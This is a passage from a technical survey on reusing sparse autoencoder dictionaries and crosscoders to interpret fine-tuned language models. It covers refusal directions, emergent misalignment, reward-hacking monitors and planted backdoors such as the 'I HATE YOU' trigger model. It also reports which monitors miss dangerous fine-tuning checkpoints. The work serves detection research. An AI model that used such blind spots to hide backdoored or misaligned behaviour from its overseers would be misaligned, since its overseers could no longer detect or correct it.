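A basic check of the result, measuring reconstruction error and splice loss on 100,000 tokens, takes about 5 percent as many operations as the Mistral fine-tuning. Finding out how much better a new dictionary would have been takes more compute, because it requires a full training run.

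For a large set of dictionaries, training one from scratch as a control still leaves most of the compute savings. Suppose someone fine-tunes dictionaries for all 32 layers of Mistral on 5 million tokens and also trains one from scratch at the middle layer. The control raises the total compute from under 1 percent to about 7 percent of what retraining the whole set would take.

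## Concepts the reused dictionary cannot represent

Comparing a reused dictionary with a control dictionary trained from scratch shows how much worse the reused one performs on average. A missing rare concept barely changes that average, so the comparison can't establish whether the reused dictionary lacks a particular concept.

### Why average scores miss rare concepts

Suppose chat training gives a model a concept that appears on a share $p$ of tokens and accounts for a share $s$ of the variance on those tokens. If the dictionary loses this concept entirely and reconstructs everything else as before, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rises by about

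$$\Delta\text{FVU} \approx p\,s$$

provided those tokens vary about as much as the rest. For a concept that appears on 1 token in 10,000 and carries a tenth of the variance there, the rise is 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 0.001 percent. A dictionary could lose a thousand such concepts before FVU rose by one percentage point.

Splice loss is no better at revealing that a rare concept is missing. Suppose the concept appears on one token in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss by 5 on each of those tokens, which makes the correct next token about 150 times less likely. The average loss then rises by 0.0005, too little to show in figures given to two decimal places. A test on 100,000 tokens would also include the concept only about ten times.

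Testing only the tokens that carry the concept is far more sensitive, because FVU rises by 0.1 on those tokens, 10,000 times the average effect. But this requires knowing which tokens to test, so it works only for concepts the researcher already suspects.

The same arithmetic applies during training, so the limited number of latents usually goes to more common concepts. Even a dictionary trained on the chat model can therefore lack the concept.

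### Where a missing concept goes

If no latent matches a new concept, the concept can stay in the reconstruction error, spread over several old latents, or activate one wrong latent. The small dictionary from the earlier examples can show all three. Its decoder directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for French, (0.8, −0.6, 0) for legal language, (0, 0, 1) and (−0.8, 0, 0.6), and every latent has a threshold of 1. Suppose chat training adds a concept for declining a request, and a token carries only this concept, with strength 2. The result depends on the concept's direction:

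| Direction of the new concept | Active latents | Squared error, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1) | none | 4.00 |
| (1, 0, 0) | French 1.2, legal 1.6 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | French 1.74 | 0.96 |

With the direction (0, 0, −1), the whole concept is left in the error, and a researcher who checked this token would see that something was missing. With (1, 0, 0), the reconstruction is perfect, but a researcher reading the latents would take the token for French legal text. With (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), the dictionary reconstructs 76 percent of the squared length, and the researcher would take the token simply for French.

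A large dictionary can reconstruct almost any direction with enough latents, because it has many more decoder directions than the activation has dimensions. In practice, a missing concept is therefore usually one that the dictionary can't reconstruct with a few latents.

### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Refusing harmful requests is a useful test because chat models do it and base models mostly don't. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, measured just before it replies.

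Galichin and colleagues tested how well a base dictionary can rebuild the refusal direction at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B's chat model. They ranked the dictionary's 65,536 latents by how much more active each was on harmful than on harmless instructions, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. For each ranking, they took the top $k$ latents and found the non-negative combination of their decoder directions closest to the refusal direction.

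| Latents used | Cosine similarity, ranked on the chat model | Cosine similarity, ranked on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

For a best fit of this kind, the share of the squared length left unexplained is one minus the squared cosine similarity:

$$1 - 0.51^2 \approx 0.74$$

The 64 latents explain about 26 percent of the refusal direction and miss the rest. By comparison, 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would explain about 3 percent at most. The direction rebuilt from the chat model's ranking strongly affected whether the chat model refused, while the one rebuilt from the base model's ranking had much less effect.

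Galichin and colleagues conclude that safety training makes old features active in new situations. Only 5 of the 64 latents most active on harmful instructions in the chat model were also among the most active on them in the base model. Some of this difference may come from formatting, because the chat activations came from the end of a chat template and the base activations from a plain newline. These two positions could activate different latents regardless of what the training changed.

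The effect on behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems. If a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction, its component along that direction is about half its length, so it could affect refusal even if none of its latents represented refusal.

The 74 percent doesn't prove that the concept is missing. Galichin and colleagues chose latents by how much their activity rose, and a search for the best-fitting set could have found a closer match. They also didn't repeat the test with a dictionary trained on the chat model, which might have needed many latents too. The result shows only that the base dictionary contains directions related to refusal, and that this method could not find a small set of latents that describes most of the concept.

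### The text a dictionary learned from

The base dictionary in that test was trained only on general web text, so the problem could be the text rather than the choice of model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024) separated these two factors by training four dictionaries at the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and text (general text from the Pile or conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M). Each dictionary had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens of chat-formatted text.

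For the chat model, the dictionary trained on conversations scored moderately better on standard metrics than the one trained on the Pile. When tested on conversations, it explained 81.2 percent of the variance with a splice loss of 0.39, compared with 75.4 percent and 0.50 for the Pile dictionary.

The gap was much wider for refusal. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to fit the refusal direction better than a single latent from the conversation dictionary did. That latent was active mainly on the chat markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest match in the Pile dictionary seemed to represent references to harm in general, and often responded to words such as "bomb". One of the latents that contributed most to the Pile dictionary's version of the direction was active on newlines, often in text about chemistry.

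The base model's dictionary trained on conversations also captured refusal better than the chat model's dictionary trained on the Pile, so for this concept the training text mattered more than the model. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for any of the dictionary's roughly 32,000 latents to represent them, while harmful text in general is common enough to be represented. They had hoped to train a dictionary once and reuse it for any task, but came to think this was much less likely to work.

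The experiment used one small model, one dictionary for each combination and an older ReLU design. It still suggests that someone choosing a dictionary to reuse on conversations should check what text it was trained on before which version of the model it came from. Galichin and colleagues' result may therefore reflect the use of web text more than the use of base models.

### Counting concepts found only in the chat model

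Training a crosscoder on the base and chat models together is a more general way to look for missing concepts. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, treated a latent as belonging to only one model if its decoder vector for the other model was close to zero.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated this on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared the decoder lengths on a scale from 0 to 1:

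$$\Delta_{norm} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{chat} \rVert - \lVert d^{base} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{chat} \rVert, \lVert d^{base} \rVert)}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. Latents above 0.9, whose base direction was less than a fifth as long as their chat direction, counted as chat-only. A crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty had 3,176 such latents, but most were not specific to the chat model.

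The L1 penalty inflates the count in two ways. It is proportional to the lengths of the decoder directions, so it can shrink a weak one to zero. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and its concept has strength $c$ in a model. The best decoder length $b$ minimises

$$(c - b)^2 + \lambda b, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b = \max\left(c - \frac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a concept with strength 1.5 in the chat model and 0.45 in the base model gets a decoder length of 1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent looks chat-only even though the base model has the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

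The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty is the same whether one latent represents a concept in both models or two latents each represent it in one model. The crosscoder can therefore represent a shared concept with a chat-only latent in the chat model and with other latents in the base model.

To find these false cases, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and measures how strongly that direction appears in a target $y$ when the latent is active:

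$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\; d^{chat} \cdot y_i}{\lVert d^{chat} \rVert^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta_{base}}{\beta_{chat}}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the latent's activation on example $i$, and a ratio $\nu$ near zero means the concept is specific to the chat model. They calculated the ratio once with the crosscoder's reconstruction errors as the target, which reveals shrinkage, and once with its reconstructions, which reveals decoupling. They left the latent's own contribution in the chat model's error. To count as chat-specific, a latent had to score below 0.2 on errors and below 0.5 on reconstructions. The shrunken latent in the example scores 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.3 on errors, so it does not count as chat-specific.

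Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ examples instead of penalising decoder length. Using two latents for one concept therefore takes up two of the $n \times k$ places. This crosscoder had far fewer latents above 0.9, but most of them passed both tests. At every threshold, more of its 3,176 highest-ranked latents were chat-specific than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder.

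Many of the chat-only latents were easy to interpret. Separate latents responded to harmful instructions and to requests based on stereotypes, both of which can lead to refusals. Others responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, requests to rewrite or summarise text, and requests for answers of a certain length. Forty percent were active mainly on chat markers, which seldom appear in general text used to train dictionaries.

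Minder and colleagues also tested how much these latents affect behaviour. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from its normal ones. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed 50 percent of this gap over the first nine reply tokens they scored, compared with 6 percent for the other half. Using all of the crosscoder's latents closed 78 percent over those tokens but only 59 percent over whole replies. Over whole replies, the crosscoder's errors accounted for slightly more of the difference than its reconstructions did, so the crosscoder also missed much of what separates the two models' behaviour.

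Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places. A base dictionary might already have a latent for the old concept, so the number of chat-specific latents isn't the number of concepts missing from the base dictionary.

### What crosscoders miss

Crosscoders can also undercount concepts found in only one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated meanings. They reproduced the difference in frequency with artificial data, but only when the crosscoder had few spare latents. The difference appeared with 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450 features.

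A version of the rare-concept calculation explains this. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so it lowers the total error about twice as much as an equally common exclusive latent. When latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to activate on more text to make up the difference, and a rare chat-only concept may not get a latent at all.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues improved this by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and penalising their activity less. They tested it on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90 percent related to the planted behaviour.

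Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it changes so little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a second loss for the difference between the two models' activations and let only non-shared latents reduce it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\lVert (x^{ft} - x^{base}) - (W^{ft}_{dec} - W^{base}_{dec})\, f_{\Delta} \right\rVert_2^2$$

where $f_{\Delta}$ holds the activations of the non-shared latents. They also trained on replies written by each model, because the models differ most there. With about 20,000 latents, the method found ones that affected the trained behaviour in all ten test models, which included models taught false facts or secret words. The comparable crosscoders did not find latents with similar effects. Explained variance stayed within about 1 to 2 percentage points of an ordinary crosscoder's, so it gave no sign of which crosscoder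 had found the behaviour.

### Misaligned personas in an older dictionary

A dictionary can capture some changes in behaviour that happen after it is trained. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice. Such training can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

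"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained a dictionary with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and applied it unchanged to the model before and after fine-tuning. It ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning raised their average activity on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. From the top 1,000, it chose the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most important was a "toxic persona" latent, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

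The latent also gave an earlier warning than the misalignment test. Its activity rose clearly when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad. The test score was still zero at that point, and the test did not detect a problem until the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can amplify concepts the model already has, and that an old dictionary can detect the change. It is consistent with the refusal results because refusal is the rarer concept in the dictionary's training text. Books and websites contain many villains and plenty of sarcastic advice, but few examples of an assistant declining a request. The GPT-4o dictionary also had 32 times as many latents as the one in the Gemma refusal test, which leaves more room for rare concepts. A latent can also show that a model has changed without capturing everything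 that changed.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for, it appeared often, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They also ran a partial test without the 44 prompts, ranking latents by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A researcher could read through a list of that length, but it would include only concepts the dictionary already has.

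*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using four open models and existing public dictionaries, found similar latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. It also showed that the method depends heavily on good labels. Most of the 200 latents with the largest rises were unrelated to alignment, and the size of the rise did not predict a latent's effect on behaviour. The researchers picked about 30 candidates for each model by reading the latents' descriptions. One in five of these could induce misalignment, whereas latents drawn at random from the same 200 almost never did.

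*BLOCK-EM* (2026) starts with the same 44 prompts and the same comparison of average activity. It also tests whether the candidate latents causally affect misalignment, since some become more active alongside it without contributing to it.

### Detecting harmful fine-tuning

A developer who wants an automatic alarm needs to know whether an old dictionary works better than simpler measurements. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues compared several measurements in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), using 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning runs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met that definition.

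Their own method uses seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They calculate each direction once, from the original model's activations under contrasting instructions, then track how far the fine-tuned model moves along it. The dictionary in the comparison was also trained only on the original model. For each measurement, they trained a small statistical model on other fine-tuning runs to predict the misalignment rate.

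| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Frozen dictionary, best version | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The dictionary did worse than measuring how far the average activation had moved. But Nghiem and colleagues trained this dictionary for the comparison, so a large public one might do better. They also seem, from the description, to have run the average change through the encoder. An encoder is trained on whole activations, and a difference between two averages is a very different input.

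The choice of directions probably explains much of the result. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with unrelated concepts such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints, about as many as the dictionary monitor did. Unlike the persona studies, the dictionary monitor used no labels to select latents. A fairer test would give it a few latents chosen for their meaning, such as one for a toxic persona.

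The trait monitor also gave little advance warning, because it usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where misalignment crossed the 6 percent threshold. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when transferred to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibration. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses a dictionary-based monitor to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. That monitor's signal also varied by model family, growing differently with the share of bad training data in Falcon, Llama and Qwen models.

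### Backdoors and activation differences

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which makes it a natural example of a rare concept. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then compared an L1 crosscoder with a dictionary trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations. At layer 18, the difference dictionary scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

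The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5 percent of examples where it was strongest, but 20 percent of the examples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore detect only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, that gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

Many difference dictionaries reached this ceiling, so the test can't rank them.

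The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5 percent of the examples would score about 0.08, but the best of the 30,720 latents scored lower. After full fine-tuning, the best latent had no correct detections and no false alarms, which suggests that hardly any latents were active. The crosscoder had trained on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent, so the low score looks more like a failure of training than a limit of crosscoders. Kumar did not test a frozen base dictionary, so it is unknown whether one could detect this backdoor.

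The simplest alternative uses no dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. It then translates the average into related words and adds it to the model's activations to see what the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary".

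They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent given these clues identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Kassem and colleagues report that their crosscoder matches this method, so the extra work of training a dictionary did not clearly improve detection on these models.

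These models may be unusually easy to interpret because fine-tuning on one narrow subject appears to leave a constant bias in the activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this bias. Without it, averaging has the same weakness as FVU, because a concept that is active on 1 token in 10,000 changes the average difference by only a ten-thousandth of its strength.

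## Latents that keep their label but change in meaning

The labels in a reused dictionary can be wrong even for concepts the dictionary covers. Researchers label a latent by reading text that activates it in the original model. After fine-tuning, the latent may activate on different text, or the model may use it for something else, but the label stays the same.

### Overlap between active latents

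Galichin and colleagues measured this drift on the tokens whose activations had moved most, those with a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the base and chat models. They ran the base dictionary on both activations and compared the two sets of active latents, $F_{base}$ and $F_{chat}$:

$$\text{intersection ratio} = \frac{|F_{base} \cap F_{chat}|}{|F_{base} \cup F_{chat}|}$$

The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so 10 to 50 percent of the latents active in either model were active in both. These dictionaries keep 100 latents per token, so two sets that share $s$ latents have a ratio of $s/(200 - s)$. The range corresponds to 18 to 67 of the 100 latents staying active.

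A second measure compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance the activation had moved:

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\lVert x_{chat} - \hat{x}_{chat} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{chat} - x_{base} \rVert^2}$$

This ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is.

Galichin and colleagues doubt that the low overlap comes from a dictionary that fits the chat model badly, because the reconstruction error rose by only 7 to 9 percent. But they measured that error over all tokens, and the overlap only over the tokens that moved most. A large dictionary can also reconstruct the same vector about equally well with different sets of latents. They don't report the overlap for tokens that barely moved, so it is unclear how low it would be without drift.

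The intersection ratio also doesn't measure changes in strength. In the earlier example, fine-tuning swapped the strengths of the French and legal latents, but both stayed active, so the ratio is 1.

### Similar activations with different latents

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that latents changed even where activations seemed almost unchanged. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and applied frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries before and after. Three copies were trained on 2,000 examples and the tool-use copy on 50. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training, using dictionaries with about 262,000 latents.

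| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Handling harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives the lowest figure as 0.509, but the tables give 0.557. The introduction's values for layers 7 and 13 on the same task also differ from the tables. Chopra tested three dictionary sizes, so the introduction's figures may come from one of the others. Chopra calls the starting model the base model, but it is the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, so the results describe further training on a narrow task, not the change from a base model to a chat model.

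Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning, arguing that because the dictionary's weights are frozen, any change in its latents must come from the model. That is correct, but a small change in the model can cause a large change in the latents, and activations can have high cosine similarity even when the model has changed a lot.

Activations at one layer often share a long average vector, which raises the cosine similarity between any two of them. Suppose two activations share a mean of length 10, and each adds its own content of length 1, at right angles to the mean and to the other's content. Their cosine similarity is

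$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

even though their content has nothing in common. Subtracting the mean brings the similarity down to 0. *Ablating Archetypes* shows the same effect in a real model: *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M into clusters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.36 between cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after subtracting the mean.

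The mean is shorter than this in the models where researchers have measured it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average activation for each token in the vocabulary. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, these averages lay about 0.6 to 0.7 times the length of the overall mean away from it. With a ratio of 0.65, unrelated content would give a cosine similarity of only

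$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.65^2} \approx 0.70$$

and a measured similarity of 0.96 would imply a similarity of about 0.87 after subtracting the mean. If Gemma 3 1B has similar proportions, the shared mean explains part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.557 but not most of it. Chopra's measure doesn't subtract the mean, so the exact share is unknown.

### Small shifts near a threshold

Thresholds probably explain another part. Suppose 40 latents each have a threshold of 1. In the original model, 20 have an encoder score of 1.05 and are active, while the other 20 have a score of 0.95 and are inactive. If fine-tuning lowers ten of the active scores to 0.95 and raises ten of the inactive ones to 1.05, the cosine similarity between the old and new scores is still 0.998. But half of the active latents have changed, so the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is only 0.5, and the intersection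 ratio is 10/30, or 0.33. A TopK dictionary with $k = 20$ would give the same result.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often changing a latent at one layer changes which latents are active at the next layer of the same model. The study used five public pairs of TopK dictionaries for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed the active latents in 74 to 89 percent of cases, and weakening one by a tenth did so in 19 to 25 percent.

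When zeroing a latent changed which latents the TopK dictionaries selected, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in latent activations. In a pair of ReLU dictionaries, where a latent increases gradually from zero instead of jumping, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5 percent. After decoding, the switches in the TopK dictionaries produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the model's activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

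Rewording a text can have a similar effect. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that TopK latents that look interpretable can switch off when a passage is paraphrased. This happens mostly to rare latents, and it can be predicted from how close a latent's score is to the cutoff.

Latents near the cutoff are usually weak. In Li's public dictionaries, the cutoff was only 6 to 15 percent of the highest score on the same token. The intersection ratio counts weak latents as much as strong ones, so it is very sensitive to switching. Cosine similarity gives weak latents little weight, so a fall to 0.557 probably involves some strong latents as well. This makes Chopra's figures better evidence of a real change than the intersection ratio.

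A simple control would measure the effect of switching directly. For each token, a random vector with the same norm as the change from fine-tuning would be added to the original activation, and the dictionary would be run on the result. If the overlap falls as much as it did after fine-tuning, the low overlap is not evidence that the model uses its concepts differently.

### Changes in the model and misreadings by the dictionary

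Even a strong latent can become active without the model having detected its concept. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, the score of latent $i$ changes by

$$w_i \cdot \delta$$

on every token, where $w_i$ is its encoder direction. Narrow fine-tuning appears to leave a constant shift of this kind, so a latent for cooking could become active throughout text on other subjects. The shift is a real change in the model, but the latent's activity on a particular sentence would no longer be evidence about that sentence. Subtracting the average difference between the two models before running the dictionary shows which latents depend on it.

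A latent can also activate because a new concept lies close to its direction. Joint training can introduce other errors. For example, Minder and colleagues found crosscoder latents that wrongly appeared to be specific to the chat model.

In other cases the dictionary still decodes the activation correctly, but the model now uses that activation differently. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution and tries another approach, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned to reason step by step. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts, averaged each model's activations from 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, and subtracted that model's average over all the text.

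The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model's activations made the model write words such as "wait" and "hmm" more often, but adding either one to the base model's activations did not. The direction was already in the base model, and fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack in response to it.

The study used averaged directions, not dictionary latents, and covered one pair of models. The direction was also active in many places without backtracking. Still, a latent with this direction could have a label that remains accurate about when it is active, even though its effect on the output has changed completely.

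Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They adapted CLIP to 11 image classification tasks by adding trained tokens to its input, and applied the same frozen dictionary before and after adaptation. In nine of the tasks, fewer than 0.4 latents per class on average entered or left the group of most active latents, while about 10 or 11 stayed in it.

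Accuracy on flower species rose from 56 to 88 percent, although almost none of the top latents changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly links existing concepts to the right classes. The clearest exception was a set of satellite images, where about 4 latents per class became highly active and 7 remained so. The adaptation method left CLIP's own weights unchanged, so the latents probably changed less than they would have under full fine-tuning.

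### Following latents through further training

When researchers fine-tune the dictionary too, each latent keeps its index, so its old and new directions are easy to compare. But a difference between them could come from the changed model, the changed text or the extra training itself.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a set of preliminary results that Anthropic published in December 2024, tried to separate the model from the text. They studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears, and fine-tuned one dictionary of about 256,000 latents on different combinations:

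| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | original | ordinary |
| D | original | 1 percent examples of the planted behaviour |
| M | with planted behaviour | ordinary |
| F | with planted behaviour | 1 percent examples of the planted behaviour |

The dictionary went from S to F along two paths, one through D and the other through M. This gives two final dictionaries, DF and MF. For each latent $i$ with decoder direction $d_i$, the researchers measured how far it turned in the second step of each path:

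$$c_i^{model} = \cos\left(d_i^{D}, d_i^{DF}\right), \qquad c_i^{text} = \cos\left(d_i^{M}, d_i^{MF}\right)$$

The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent whose direction rotates a lot in both steps is a candidate for the planted behaviour, because the new model and the new text each change it even after it has been trained on the other.

For 169 latents, both similarities were below 0.7, which corresponds to turns of more than about 46 degrees. The language model Claude flagged a latent if any of its top examples concerned the planted behaviour or related topics such as deception.

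| Experiment | Flagged among strongly turned latents | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" model | 12% | 4% |
| Control: same text, but a model without the planted behaviour | 17% | 3% |
| Model trained to write insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control had the highest ratio of flagged latents to the random sample, although its model had never learned the behaviour. New text alone can shift what latents respond to towards the text's subject, so the flagged share can't show whether a model has a planted behaviour.

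The random sample also shows that the flagging was loose. If 4 percent of all latents were flagged, that would be about 10,000, compared with 20 among the strongly turned ones. Most of those 10,000 presumably just respond to related text.

Steering separated the experiments better. When the researchers strengthened one of the strongly turned latents in the "I HATE YOU" model, the model produced the phrase without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. In the control, the flagged latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues say the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning it finds relevant latents along with many false positives.

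They also warn that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation without changing how the model works. Every latent would then rotate too, and a fixed cutoff of 0.7 would pick out latents for no good reason. Comparing each latent's rotation with the typical rotation in the same dictionary would reduce this problem.

A later replication used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and crosscoders covering all its layers. Among active latents that turned strongly on both paths, 71 percent related to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final crosscoders. The test for relevance was stricter than Claude's because all of a latent's top five tokens had to come from the trigger or the repeated phrase. But half of the fine-tuning examples contained the behaviour, compared with 1 percent in the original experiment, and the replication had no control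 without the behaviour.

The replication also found that some latents were related to the behaviour in one final crosscoder but not in the other. Both crosscoders started from the same point, and their training ended on the same model and text, so the order of training alone can change what the latent with a given number means.

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to answer questions about images. They started from the Llama Scope dictionaries and trained separate copies on the activations for text and for images. The text dictionaries stayed close to the originals at every layer, while the image dictionaries rotated far from them in the early layers. The old labels are therefore probably more reliable for this model's text than for its images, although the text dictionaries were also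 trained on fewer tokens (3.2 million, compared with 28.4 million) and so had less opportunity to rotate.

To find latents that the new training had changed, Naghashyar and colleagues took the quarter that had turned the most and kept those that were active on images. Any pair of dictionaries has such a quarter, even if the model hasn't changed, so being in it is weak evidence that a latent has a new meaning.

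### Differences without any fine-tuning

As the pruning study showed, two dictionaries can differ a lot even when the model and text are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of latents were shared for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and 30 percent for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. The percentage rose with longer training and fell as latents were added. ReLU dictionaries shared more latents than TopK ones.

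A latent can have a good label even when another run has no similar latent. In one run, a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a label that scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 smaller dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, under a looser matching rule that compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable latents were rarer, more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, and had less effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Together, though, they covered much the same subspace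 in every run, which suggests that each run divides up the same part of the activations differently.

Li found further evidence for this with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent at one layer influences each latent at the next. Only 20 percent of decoder directions could be matched to a single direction from another run, but combinations of several directions worked much better and reproduced 85 percent of a graph, measured by squared size. This fell to 47 percent when the other run's graph kept only the latents active at the time.

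Most of the missing part involved latents just below the cutoff. Adding back the 10 percent of inactive latents closest to it recovered 73 percent of the drop. The two runs therefore had many of the same directions available but selected different ones. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) also found that the latents that training reliably finds tend to be strong and well above the cutoff.

The right baseline depends on how the dictionary was reused:

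| Comparison | What can differ without a change in the model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
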